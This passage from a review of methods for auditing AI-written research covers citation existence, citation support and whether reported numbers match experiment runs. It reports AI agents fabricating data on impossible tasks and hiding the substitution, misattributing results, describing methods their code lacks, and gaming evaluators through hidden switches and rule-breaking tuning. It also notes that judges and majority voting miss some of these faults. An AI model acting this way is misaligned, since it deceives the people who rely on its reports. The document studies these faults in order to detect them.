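The false-alarm rates of GPTZero and GPT-5.2 were much higher on the real-world set than on the generated set. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 sound references in the generated set but 1,379 of the 2,889 in the real-world set. A benchmark of clean database records can therefore greatly understate how often a checker flags sound references. Shi and colleagues argue that their generated faults resemble natural ones, because GPTZero caught the same share of both, but that comparison covers only faulty references.

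CiteAudit's own system performed best on real-world references, with a precision of 75%. But 14% of the references in that set were faulty. If only 0.1% were faulty, the same error rates would give a precision of about 2%.

CiteTracer appeared to do even better on natural fabrications, labelling 796 of 807 references from rejected ICLR submissions as hallucinated and the other 11 as "potential". The test included no sound references, so it can't measure false alarms. It probably also overstates sensitivity. ICLR found the cases with an automated lookup before people confirmed them, so the test is unlikely to include fabrications that the lookup missed.

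These scores also measure more than the detection of fabricated references, because many of the planted faults are a changed year, venue or page number on a real work. Abbonato describes CheckIfExist's procedure and scoring rules but reports no accuracy test.

Asking a model whether a cited work exists is a bad substitute for looking it up if the model has no reliable search. Xu and colleagues gave their 13 models 100 references, half of them invalid, and the average accuracy was 38%, which is worse than guessing. They turned on web search through an outside service, which may not have activated each vendor's full search tools. GPT-5.5 did far better in the newer CiteTracer test.

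Some methods check citations without looking them up. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined 69,557 citations from ten models and found that 95.6% of those that at least three models agreed on were accurate. Agreement can help filter a model's suggestions, but it favors famous papers, so a correct reference to an obscure one would probably fail this check.

### What conferences and arXiv do with a flag

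Because of the false alarms, conferences don't reject papers based on an automatic check alone. ICLR (2025) announced that it would treat hallucinated references as a violation of its code of ethics. Its checker compared each submission's references with several databases and a web search, and had what the chairs call a "significant false positive rate". Area chairs, who oversee the review of a group of papers, inspected the flagged references first. The program chairs then checked them all, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper. The conference rejected every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference without further review and let the authors appeal.

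ACL, a leading conference on computational linguistics, ran a similar check in 2026 after accepting papers. It found more than 100 accepted papers that cited non-existent works, and rejected them after people confirmed the flags. Their authors must resubmit through the normal process. Journals have been slower to act. When Topaz and colleagues did their audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected articles, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*.

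In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. The examples that 404 Media quotes include hallucinated references and leftover remarks from the model. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept an author's papers before arXiv will post them, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East explains. Research-integrity experts welcomed the rule in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. Using data that predate the rule, Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references in submissions passed arXiv's moderation, which did not systematically check bibliographies.

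### Looking references up while writing

Programs can already do nearly all of the checking needed to establish whether cited works exist. People still need to inspect the references that programs flag, but how much this matters depends on what the check is used for. At a conference, an author can lose a publication because of a false alarm, so people have to confirm each flag. A research system checking its own draft can drop any reference it cannot find, though it will lose a few sound ones.

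A writing system can also prevent fabrication by searching a database, giving the model the records it finds, and allowing the model to cite only those records. Ordinary code then copies the title, authors and identifier into the bibliography, so the model never writes an entry from memory. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references and found that tools of this kind almost never invent one. Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026), in *MuninAI*, tested a research assistant that answers from a group's own library of papers. They gave it 300 references to papers that don't exist, and it never fabricated a citation to the library, so the true fabrication rate on such requests is probably below 1%.

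Retrieval ensures only that the cited work is in the database. The model may still cite a retrieved paper on the right topic for a claim that the paper doesn't support. Tay calls this the main remaining fault, along with small errors that the tools inherit from the database. Automatic repair can also create such faults. If a system replaces each reference that fails the lookup with the closest real title, every entry will pass an existence check, including those for papers whose contents weren't used in the writing.

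## Whether the cited works support what is said of them

A manuscript can cite a real paper for something the paper doesn't say. Citation support, or citation faithfulness, means that a cited work says what the manuscript cites it for. A checker judges one claim against one source at a time, and there are four main verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | A hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Support | The source states the claim or directly implies it | The manuscript reports a trial's result but cites a review that only repeats it |
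| Partial support | The source backs a weaker or narrower claim | The source found that people who sleep less catch more colds, and the manuscript says that short sleep causes colds |
| Irrelevance | The source doesn't address the claim | The source studied the right drug but never measured the outcome in question |
| Contradiction | The source says the opposite | The source's introduction gives the claim as the common view, and its results refute it |

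Studies draw the lines between these verdicts differently. Many count citing the review in the first row as an error. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) gives three reasons: readers don't find the claim in its original form, the wrong people get the credit, and second-hand citations often contain errors of their own. A program that only looks for the claim in the cited text will pass this citation. Raters could also disagree about the correlation case, because one who thinks "causes" is the whole point of the sentence will call it unsupported.

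A source can fully support a claim and still not be good enough for the purpose. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, treats whether a source is good enough as a separate question, which depends on the study's design, age and population. A supported claim can also be false. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had three AI tools write reviews of 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern. One review described the plume as warm, moist air, as several of the articles do, but in the original definition it is warm, dry air above a moist layer. A support check would pass this description, so catching the error takes an expert who judges the statement itself, as experts did for reports by Kosmos, an AI research system.

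### How often human authors get it wrong

Medical researchers have counted these errors in human-written papers since the 1980s. Baethge and Jergas pooled 46 studies of about 32,000 "quotations", meaning statements that rely on a cited source, and estimated that 16.9% were wrong in some way. Major errors, where the source doesn't back the claim at all, made up 8.0% of quotations. In one example, an author wrote that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that never mention the syndrome. Minor errors, such as writing "42 patients" for 42 abscesses in 40 patients, made up 7.8%. Second-hand citations made up 5.3% in the 18 studies that counted them.

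The studies behind this average differ widely, and the researchers estimate that a new study could find a total error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. They found no improvement over the four decades. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, an earlier analysis by the same pair (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), gave a much higher total of 25.4%, mostly because of how errors were counted. Some studies had divided the number of errors by the number of references, although papers often cite the same reference more than once. When the researchers adjusted the older set of studies for this, the total fell to 17.0%.

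So a machine-written manuscript with a few unsupported citations is not unusual by human standards, at least in medicine. Other fields may differ. These studies also cover mainly original research articles, so they give little idea of the rate in literature reviews.

### Having a model compare claim and source

SourceCheckup, a tool for checking medical answers, shows how the automatic method works. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, describe these steps:

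1. GPT-4 splits the text into statements that a checker can judge separately. For example, a sentence that gives the rate of a disease as 28.4% for men and 1.2% for women becomes two statements.
2. A program downloads every cited page or PDF and extracts the text.
3. GPT-4 compares each statement with each source and decides whether the source contains the information needed to support it. Three statements and two sources make six comparisons.
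4. A statement counts as supported if at least one source supports it.

The third step tests a relation close to what researchers call entailment. A text entails a claim if anyone who accepts the text must also accept the claim. When sources are long, a checker may first retrieve the most relevant passages and compare only those with the claim. A small model can do the judging. Fischer and colleagues use MiniCheck, which they describe as comparable to GPT-4 on such tests. It has fewer than a billion parameters, so a research group can check unpublished work on its own computers. Their reading agent must also produce a supporting sentence from the source before it answers, or else abstain, so that a person has something specific to check.

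SourceCheckup's splitting step worked well. A doctor found all 330 extracted statements in the original answers, and the step missed only six. For the comparison step, three doctors judged 284 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with their majority verdict on 88%. This was higher than the average agreement between the doctors, but a majority verdict is less erratic than one doctor's and so easier to match. The 88% also doesn't show whether GPT-4's mistakes were mostly missed faults or false alarms.

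When GPT-4 could search the web, about 30% of its statements had no support in the sources it cited, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. The later version of this study, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), found much the same for GPT-4o with web search. Both models are old, and a short answer to a patient's question is a different kind of text from a research paper. But *Accuracy Is Not Enough* tested the newer GPT-5 on an exam for orthopaedic trainees and found that a third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented, even when some of its answers were correct.

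### Where the automatic check fails

A checker has to be able to read a source to judge whether it supports a claim. This was rarely a problem for SourceCheckup, because the models mostly cited public health websites and only 3% to 7% of the working links led to sites with a paywall. Research papers are much harder to get. Al Kalbani and colleagues asked two coding agents to find the 102 articles on the Spanish plume, with and without a university library login. The login raised the number found from 42 to 82 for OpenAI's Codex and from 15 to 79 for Anthropic's Claude Code. The agents weren't checking citations, but a checker would meet the same barriers. Besides subscriptions, these included a publisher's site that refused one agent's requests and older articles that exist online only as scanned images.

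A checker should report "could not read" as a separate result. Counting unread sources as failing to support the claim creates false alarms, and leaving them out limits the error rate to sources that are easy to open.

Many checkers read only the abstract, which is usually free, so they can miss support in a table or the methods section. They can also pass a claim that repeats an abstract's overstatement of the paper's results.

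Claims that rest on several sources are also hard to check. Suppose the claim is that method A is faster than method B, with one paper cited for the speed of each. Neither paper alone supports the comparison, so a tool that tests one source at a time, like SourceCheckup, will flag a sound sentence. Giving the judge both papers at once solves this, but makes it easier to overlook a third, irrelevant citation in the same sentence. SourceCheckup's fourth step can also miss an irrelevant citation, because a statement passes if one source supports it.

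A tool can also find the right passage and misread it. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools the PDFs of all 102 articles and asked for a supporting quotation from each article. Every quotation from Codex (running GPT-5.6 Sol) and Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5) appeared word for word in the article, as did 94 of 101 from Google's NotebookLM. But when the tools had to classify each article as discussing the plume substantially or only mentioning it, they classed 40% to 79% of the passing mentions as substantial. A script can confirm that a quotation is real, but not that it supports the manuscript's claim.

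Some checkers never open the cited source. Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors that included 90 misrepresented citations, and gave Claude Code access to arXiv and detailed instructions for checking citations, but in the astrophysics runs it never retrieved a cited paper. Their own system, Skepthical, has to retrieve the papers. It caught 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, where no other system caught more than 26.7%. In machine learning it caught 53.3%, about the same as the best systems without forced retrieval (58% to 60%). The models probably knew that literature better, and more of the planted errors there could be caught from general knowledge, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper.

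Even with forced retrieval, the checker missed about half of the errors. Some were subtle, such as a cited value shifted by one standard deviation. Skepthical also checks only the statements it identifies as key, so it may not have examined some of the altered sentences.

The name of a check can also overstate what the check tests. In a system described by Wang and colleagues, the audit of the finished report includes an item called "citation authenticity", which tests whether the PDF of each reference exists and whether the text cites it. The item does not test whether the reference supports the claim it is cited for.

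### OpenBioRQ: real papers, wrong claims

In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) checked separately whether cited works exist and whether they support the claims they are cited for. The test gave AI agents biomedical questions that nobody has answered yet and ten tools for searching databases. Because there was no answer key, an agent couldn't pass by reproducing the expected source. The audit covers three open-weight models: GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4.

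Only about 35 of the 4,863 citations in the machine-written manuscripts (0.7%) led to no record of the cited work. An early version of the audit counted more than ten times as many because it treated temporary database failures as missing papers.

GLM-5.1 checked each claim against the title and abstract of the work cited for it. Claude Opus 4.7 then independently judged nearly the same set of citations.

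| Agent | Real citations | Supported | Partly supported | Wrong paper | Wrong paper, according to Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| All | 4,649 | 37.4% | 46.7% | 15.9% | 10.6% |

In one of the wrong-paper cases, an agent wrote that a vaccine was about 91% effective and named the right trial, but the identifier it gave belonged to an eye study. The figure was roughly right. A claim with a wrong citation can still be true, but a reader can't confirm it by following the link.

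The overall figure of 15.9% mostly reflects DeepSeek-V4, which produced 72% of the citations. Weighting each agent equally would give about 30%, but GLM-5.1's part of that average is based on only 97 citations. GLM-5.1 also judged its own citations, but it ranked itself last, so there is no sign that it favored itself.

The two judges disagreed more about partial support than about wrong papers. Opus 4.7 called 28.1% of citations partly supported, which leaves roughly 61% fully supported. GLM-5.1 called 46.7% partly supported, which leaves roughly 37%. Partial support also includes some serious faults. When Jeong had 25 partly supported citations judged again under a strict yes-or-no rule, 10 were judged unsupported. A figure for "supported or partly supported" citations is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also shows how its judge used "partly supported".

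Reading only abstracts seems to have had little effect on the total. When 149 citations were rechecked against the full text, 16.1% fell in the wrong-paper category. But the total would also stay the same if equal numbers of verdicts changed in each direction, and with 149 citations the true figure could be several points higher or lower.

The human evidence is thin. An author without medical expertise judged 50 citations without seeing the models' verdicts. The sample deliberately included many citations that a model had flagged or that the two models disagreed on. The author marked 6 as wrong, while GLM-5.1 marked 18 and Opus 4.7 marked 11. Both models flagged 5 of the author's 6. Their other flags could be false alarms or faults that a non-expert couldn't see. Agreement with the author, measured by kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.29 for GLM-5.1 and 0.51 for Opus 4.7.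 The two models agreed much better with each other, with a kappa of 0.76 on the larger set of 118 citations from which the 50 came. They may both be right, or they may share a bias.

The closest human baseline is the 8.0% rate of major errors in medical papers. The agents' rates, 10.6% to 15.9%, are higher, but the agents were answering unsolved questions, and model judges reading abstracts may be stricter than human raters who have the whole paper. These differences make the comparison too rough to show that the agents cite much worse than people do.

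Jeong also checked about 360 citations in reference answers that a language model had written for the benchmark. Nearly all the cited papers existed, but about 74% of the citations pointed to the wrong paper, and a second judge found nearly the same rate. Model-written answers like these therefore can't serve as an answer key for citations in such tests.

Longer machine-written texts have had less scrutiny. In *SurveyGraph*, Yuan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audited 160 sentences from literature surveys written by their own system and found that 80.6% had at least partial support. *BizSage* (2026) reports that about 40% of the real citations in surveys by another system, InternAgent-1.5, came from unrelated fields. This is the easiest kind of irrelevance to detect, because a program only has to compare topics. In the reviews that Al Kalbani and colleagues commissioned, NotebookLM used two direct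 quotations. It attributed one to an article that doesn't contain it (the sentence comes from a referee's comment on the manuscript) and gave the wrong page for the other. The expert who checked quotations in Claude Code's review found no errors in the part examined.

### Designing an expert spot check

Experts can't read every cited paper, so they check a sample to measure how often a model judge is wrong. The sample has to be random, so the organizers list every pair of claim and source in the papers under test and let a program draw from the list. Raters who choose claims that look suspicious will find more errors, but they can't use those claims to estimate how common errors are.

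It helps to sample each kind of claim separately, such as background statements, reported numbers, descriptions of methods, and statements about how one work relates to another. Stratified sampling of this sort ensures that rare kinds are included, but the overall rate then needs weighting by each kind's share of all claims. Yuan and colleagues had people check 108 links that their system had inferred between papers. The evidence at least partly supported 80.6% of the links saying that one paper "improves" on another, but only 52.8% of those saying that it "extends" another. Overall, 68.5% of the sample passed. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 36 links of each of three kinds, although "extends" links made up 61% of the 2,091 links in the data. Weighting each kind by its share of the data lowers the overall figure to about 62%.

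Two raters should judge each pair independently, using the full text of the source. They shouldn't know the model's verdict or which system wrote the manuscript. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave all their reviews the same citation format so that the style wouldn't reveal the tool. Baethge and Jergas also recommend two independent raters, with separate categories for major, minor and second-hand errors. In the seven studies that reported agreement between raters, the average kappa was 0.73, so even careful raters will disagree on some pairs. A third rater or a discussion can settle those cases, but the organizers should publish the original level of agreement because it shows how clear the categories were.

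A small sample can miss a substantial error rate. If 10% of citations are wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of 30 is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%. If raters find no errors in 30 citations, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true error rate is about 9.5%. Dividing three by the sample size approximates this limit, giving 10% here. To bring the limit down to 1%, raters would need to check about 300 citations without finding an error.

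That calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they tend to cluster within texts, as the SourceCheckup results suggest. The answers that the doctor examined contained 4.6 statements on average. If 30% of statements were unsupported and these were spread at random, only about one answer in five would have none. But slightly more than half of the answers from GPT-4 with web search had no unsupported statements. The two figures come from different sets of answers, but the gap between them is large.

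Because errors cluster within papers, it is better to spread the citations checked over many papers. If the 30 citations come from three papers, ten from each, and the correlation between errors in the same paper is 0.2, the sample carries about as much information as 11 independent citations. Finding no errors then rules out only error rates above about 24%. The margin of error should account for this clustering, as Zubeldia and colleagues do by repeatedly resampling whole papers instead of single errors.

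### Correcting the model's count

A small expert sample can also correct the verdicts of a model that has judged every citation. The citations that the model flags are a mixture of real faults that it caught and sound citations that it flagged by mistake:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

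GLM-5.1 flagged 15.9% of the citations in OpenBioRQ as pointing to the wrong paper. If its sensitivity were 0.80 and its specificity 0.95, the true rate would be (0.159 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 14.5%. Both values are illustrative assumptions, because no expert study has measured them. The 50 citations that the author judged can't be used to estimate them directly, because that sample contains too many disputed cases.

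The estimated true rate depends heavily on specificity, because most of the citations are to the right paper. The same flagged rate gives an estimate of 8.4% if specificity is 0.90, but only 1.4% if it is 0.85. Sensitivity matters much less: lowering it from 0.80 to 0.70 raises the estimate from 14.5% to 16.8%. Experts therefore need to check many sound citations. If they check 200 and find a specificity of 0.95, the margin of error is about three percentage points, and that uncertainty alone means the true rate could be anywhere from 11% to 18%.

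Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, makes the correction without estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. It takes the share of all citations that the model flagged as wrong and adds the average difference between the experts' labels and the model's (expert minus model) on a random sample. Suppose experts label a random 200 of the 4,649 citations. The model flagged 32 of the 200, and the experts find that 28 are wrong, including 5 that the model did not flag. The model has overcounted by 4 in 200, or two percentage points, so the corrected rate is 13.9%.

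If the citations were independent, the margin of error would be about 3.8 points, compared with 4.8 points for the experts' labels alone. To match that without the model, the experts would have to label about 320 citations. A model that agreed with the experts more often would save them more work, but the estimate would stay unbiased however often it agreed with them, as long as the sample was random. If the experts labeled only the flagged citations, the sample would not be random, and the count would miss the five wrong citations that the model passed.

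## Whether the reported numbers and methods match what was run

A manuscript's own results also need a source, which is the run that produced them. Checking a result means comparing the paper with that run's artifacts. The two can differ in at least four ways.

| Mismatch | Example, if the paper reports an accuracy of 84.0% | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented number | No run on real data gave 84.0% | The logs and the input data |
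| Misattributed number | The baseline scored 84.0%, or a single seed did and the paper gives it as the average | The label beside the number in the result files |
| Selected number | 84.0% is the best of twenty runs, and the paper leaves out the other nineteen | A complete list of runs |
| Missing method | A simpler program than the one in the paper scored 84.0% | The code |

A single result can have several of these faults. For example, a reported number may be the best of twenty runs and also come from a different method than the one the paper describes.

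### Invented numbers

The first complete research systems often made up numbers. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) tested the original version of The AI Scientist with a GPT-4o model from May 2024. Five of its twelve experiments failed because of coding errors, and four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. One experiment tested e-fold cross-validation, which saves computing time by testing a model on fewer splits of the data than usual. The system planned to try two, three, four and five splits, but its code used two every time. It also never reran the standard method, which made the new one look better. These results are dated because the model is more than two years old, and they come from a single dataset.

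Newer models still sometimes invent data when they can't finish a task honestly. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 33 tasks that couldn't be completed honestly. The right response was to stop and explain the problem. The models committed misconduct in 36 of 231 runs (15.6%), and either misconduct or a lesser fault in 34.2%. In one task, the sensor file had nine column headings and no rows. Claude reported loading 2,400 rows, gave a bearing temperature of 62.3°C and recommended a maintenance schedule. These rates don't measure how often agents invent data in ordinary research, because the benchmark used only tasks that couldn't be completed honestly.

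The instructions explain part of this behavior. The standard prompt forbade the agent to stop, ask for clarification or report failure. On the three missing-data tasks, agents finished with synthetic data in 36 of 63 runs with this prompt and in 35 of 63 without it. But the number of runs that hid the substitution fell from 13 to 2. (The paper also states that every model generated data in all three tasks, which these counts contradict.)

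A provenance check can miss invented data. If an agent makes up 2,400 rows and a script computes the averages, every number in the paper will match a line in the log. The check must also compare the file that the script loaded with the file that the user supplied, which a program can do with a row count or a hash. This is harder when the agent is supposed to collect or simulate its own data, because there is no original file to compare.

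Yang and colleagues also tried using a language model to score the runs, with a checklist for each task and either the final report or the full record. Its accuracy stayed below 85%. Since about 84% of the runs involved no misconduct, a scorer that never reported misconduct would be about as accurate on that question.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

The best evidence on misattributed numbers comes from *Beyond fabrication* (October 2026). It uses results from a benchmark called Into the Unknown, in which nine agents each wrote follow-up studies to 15 recent scientific papers. A model judge (GPT-6 Astra) passed only 21 of the 135 submissions on research integrity. It rarely found overt cheating such as hard-coded results (1% of the relevant checks). The most common faults were code that didn't match the paper (52%) and numbers the judge couldn't trace (38%).

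The judge found no mismatches between code and paper for the agent running GPT-6 Astra, but it found them in 28% of checks for the agent running Claude Opus 5.5 and in 56% to 84% for the six weakest agents. The judge used the same model as the best agent, which is a reason for caution. A second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, regraded 30 submissions and also ranked OpenAI's agents first. However, it passed 12 of the 30, while the first judge had passed 6, so the pass rate depends heavily on the judge.

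An annotator labeled 256 reported numbers from 18 submissions without seeing the automatic checker's verdicts. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors. Among the remaining 211 numbers, 158 were supported by the right result, 47 were values that belonged to something else, and 6 were missing from the files. After weighting for how the researchers drew the sample, 81% of the unsupported numbers were values that belonged to something else, such as standard deviations presented as means, baseline scores credited to the new method, or a single seed's result presented as an average over three.

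The labels look fairly dependable. A second annotator independently labeled 48 of the numbers, and the two annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.89. Kappa was 0.75 before the first annotator corrected four labels that broke the written rules. Both annotators were on the research team.

But the 81% doesn't establish that most of the unsupported numbers were misattributed. The agents' files contain so many values that almost any number matches one. When the researchers slightly altered reported numbers to make them wrong, 88% of the altered values still appeared in the files. If an agent had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, about 47 might have matched by chance, which is the number the annotator found. Some matches are plainly coincidental, such as a reported multiplier of 1.57 that appears only as a time in seconds. The baseline scores and standard deviations are more convincing cases of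 misattribution, but the study doesn't count them separately.

### Tracing a number to its result

Because almost any value occurs somewhere, a program has to check the label as well as the value. The checker in *Beyond fabrication* does this with fixed rules and no language model:

1. It extracts each number that has a decimal point, percent sign or exponent, with the words around it or the row label, column heading and caption of its table. It skips whole numbers, which are mostly counts and years.
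2. It finds every entry in the agent's result files that rounds to the same value, and ignores bulk data.
3. It scores how well the label of each entry matches the words around the number.
4. It repeats the search for up to ten decoys, which are slightly different values in the same sentence or table cell.
5. It certifies the number if the best score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every decoy.

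The score is the number of shared words divided by √(distinct words across both × words around the number). For example, if there are eight words around the number and five in the label, and three are shared, there are ten distinct words and the score is 3/√(10 × 8), or about 0.34.

For example, one paper gave a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. The files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", and no decoy scored as high, so the checker certified the number. Another paper gave an encoder's result as 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The best match, a configuration setting, scored 0.11, so the checker didn't certify the number.

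The annotator's labels make it possible to compare this checker with two alternatives. One accepts any number that appears in the files, and the other asks Claude Opus 5.5 to judge the three best-matching entries.

| Test | Unsupported numbers flagged | Supported numbers passed |
|---|---|---|
| Value occurs anywhere | 3 of 53 (6%) | 158 of 158 (100%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34 of 53 (64%) | About 150 of 158 (95%) |
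| Fixed-rule checker | 46 of 53 (87%) | 78 of 158 (49%) |

The checker is much more reliable when it certifies a number than when it doesn't. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 (92%) were supported, and the researchers had fixed its settings before labeling began. But 80 of the 126 numbers it didn't certify were also supported. Because the sample contains extra certified numbers, the table overstates the share of supported numbers that the checker would certify in ordinary use. With weighting, that share is only about 35%.

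The checker could sensibly clear what it can, with a language model sorting the rest for human inspection. In the part of the sample that the researchers hadn't used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both the checker and the model accepted were supported.

The checker also detected a difference that the integrity judge missed. It certified 76% of the numbers from GPT-6 Astra (based on only four submissions) and 63% of those from GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% to 17% for the other agents, including Claude Opus 5.5, which the judge rated almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge made only two or three number checks per submission, so Opus 5.5 may report its headline results more carefully than the rest. The researchers present this as a hypothesis because they didn't label a separate sample for that agent.

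### Google's Chain-of-Evidence audit

In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) also checked headline scores and methods. The Google Cloud team built a research system called ScientistOne and compared it with four others in May 2026. All five systems used Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each wrote 15 papers, three on each of five problems in computer systems, such as placing language models on graphics processors or moving data cheaply between clouds. Every problem came with an evaluator, a program that scores a proposed solution.

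The audit has four parts:

1. **Score verification.** A language model extracts the main score from the paper. The auditors run the submitted code through the evaluator and compare the results.
2. **Specification violation.** Five model judges read the code to see whether it breaks the rules of the task, for example by hard-coding answers. The majority decides.
3. **Reference verification.** A program looks up each reference in several databases, and a model examines near misses.
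4. **Method-code alignment.** Model judges compare the methods section with the code, again by majority. They allow simplifications but not a fundamentally different algorithm.

Some evaluators give slightly different scores each time, so the auditors ran each evaluator five times and accepted a difference of up to 1% or 3σ/|mean|, whichever is larger, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. For example, if the scores average 25 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the tolerance is 3 × 0.2/25, or 2.4%.

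| System | Score verified | Rule violations | Hallucinated references | Method matches code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |

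The score column leaves out one problem whose scores depend on hardware speed. The three AutoResearchClaw references counted as hallucinated all cite the same real paper under an informal title, so they are inaccurate rather than fabricated.

In one paper by The AI Scientist v2, the chosen solution scored 22.79 but the paper reported 25.39, about 11% more. The auditors traced 25.39 to an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to measure its effect. The model that wrote the paper received summaries from every stage of the search and used a number from the wrong one. Because 25.39 does appear in the files, catching this error requires rerunning the chosen code or linking the number to a particular run. Three other papers by the system had the same fault. One of them reported a score 4.7% too low, so the fault doesn't always make the results look better.

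A paper can also report a nearly correct score for a method that its code does not implement. An AutoResearchClaw paper on scheduling database transactions reported a score of 3,311, within about 3% of the rerun average of 3,214. It described a system called STAR, which encodes conflicts as bits and uses a fast approximation to avoid running the full simulator. The code did neither and ran the full simulator at every step. ScientistOne's only failure on this check was similar. Its paper described a search guided by a language model, but the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called one.

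The judges made 95 findings of misalignment in 25 papers, not counting papers from The AI Scientist v2. In 49 of them, a described component was missing, incomplete or replaced by something trivial. In 37, the code used a different kind of algorithm than the one described. The other nine, all from AutoResearchClaw, involved hidden switches or output shaped to inflate a score.

### The claim provenance rate

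As it writes, ScientistOne also links each sentence that contains a number to a line in the experiment log. A program compares the number with that line and the few lines around it. In the 15 papers, 627 of 639 numbers matched, a claim provenance rate of 98.1%.

Meng and colleagues found that only two to four of the 12 failures were real mismatches, a precision of 17% to 33%. The rest were false alarms. For example, the program treated the "80" in "80GB GPU" as an experimental result and read the subscript k−1 as the number −1.

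The matching rule is also loose, because the program accepts a difference of up to 5%. A reported 84.0 would match a logged 81.0, although three points is the entire improvement reported in many comparisons of machine-learning methods. The program also relies on the writer to tag the right line. If the writer tags the baseline's score and presents it as the new method's, the number will still match. The match rate is therefore good evidence that ScientistOne rarely invents numbers while writing, but weaker evidence that each number comes from the experiment the sentence describes.

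### How much the audit proves

Meng and colleagues built ScientistOne, the winning system, around the same requirements they test in their audit. Before writing, it discards solutions that a check flags for breaking the rules, and before finishing, it compares the paper's claims with their recorded sources. The results suggest that this design helps, but the other systems' developers hadn't prepared for the same test. Some of the differences are also too small to rank systems. ScientistOne had 12 verified scores out of 12 and DeepScientist had 11, but a perfect 12 is compatible with a true rate as low as 74%.

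The four other systems also had to work on unfamiliar tasks. The AI Scientist v2 is designed to train machine-learning models, so the auditors rewrote its goals, changed its prompts in 14 other places and added the evaluator to its starting code. In ten papers, the system then used the evaluator to tune its solutions, which broke the rules. The auditors attribute most of these violations to the poor fit between system and task.

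A more serious problem is that the auditors replaced the system's rule for choosing its best solution but didn't regenerate the papers. In all 15 runs, the new rule picked a different algorithm from the one the paper was based on, so the 5 of 15 for method-code alignment can't be interpreted, as the auditors partly acknowledge. They consider the score results valid, but a paper can hardly report the right score for a solution that its writer never received. The source of 25.39 is well documented, but it's unclear why the 22.79 solution counted as the chosen one. According to the appendix, the new rule takes the highest score from all stages, so it should have chosen the ablation.

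Some of AutoResearchClaw's failures also came from programs that crashed because helper files were missing from the rerun. A failed score check shows that the auditors couldn't reproduce the number, which doesn't always mean that the agent misreported it.

The model judges missed rule violations too. One task was to arrange a table so that a language model could reuse more of its earlier computation. Solutions from three systems raised their scores by moving values into the wrong columns, which the evaluator didn't check for. All five judges examined each solution, but a majority flagged only AI-Researcher's. Two flagged DeepScientist's and one flagged ScientistOne's, so the results table shows no violations for either system.

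Majority voting makes a check less sensitive when most judges miss the fault. If each of five judges independently has a 40% chance of noticing a fault, a majority will notice it only 32% of the time, while at least one will notice it 92% of the time. Flagging on a single objection would have flagged DeepScientist and ScientistOne once each and AutoResearchClaw three times, but would probably also have raised more false alarms. The method-code judges reported manipulation of the evaluator in three AutoResearchClaw papers, although the official count of violations for that system is zero.

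People reviewed every flag from the first three checks, so the faults in those columns are mostly real. But the auditors didn't measure how many faults the checks missed, and they reviewed only a sample of the method-code verdicts. The judges for rule violations and methods also used the same model as the systems they judged, so they may have made some of the same errors.

### Missing records

Auditors often can't tell whether a claim matches the run because the records contain too little information. Wang and colleagues counted these unverifiable claims separately from confirmed mismatches when they compared their own system, XCIENTIST, with three others. Among other things, they checked claims that the code behind a result implemented the proposed idea. Across three research tasks, the other systems made 114 of these claims, of which 2 were confirmed mismatches and 86 were unverifiable.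 XCIENTIST made 122, of which 1 was a confirmed mismatch and 7 were unverifiable.

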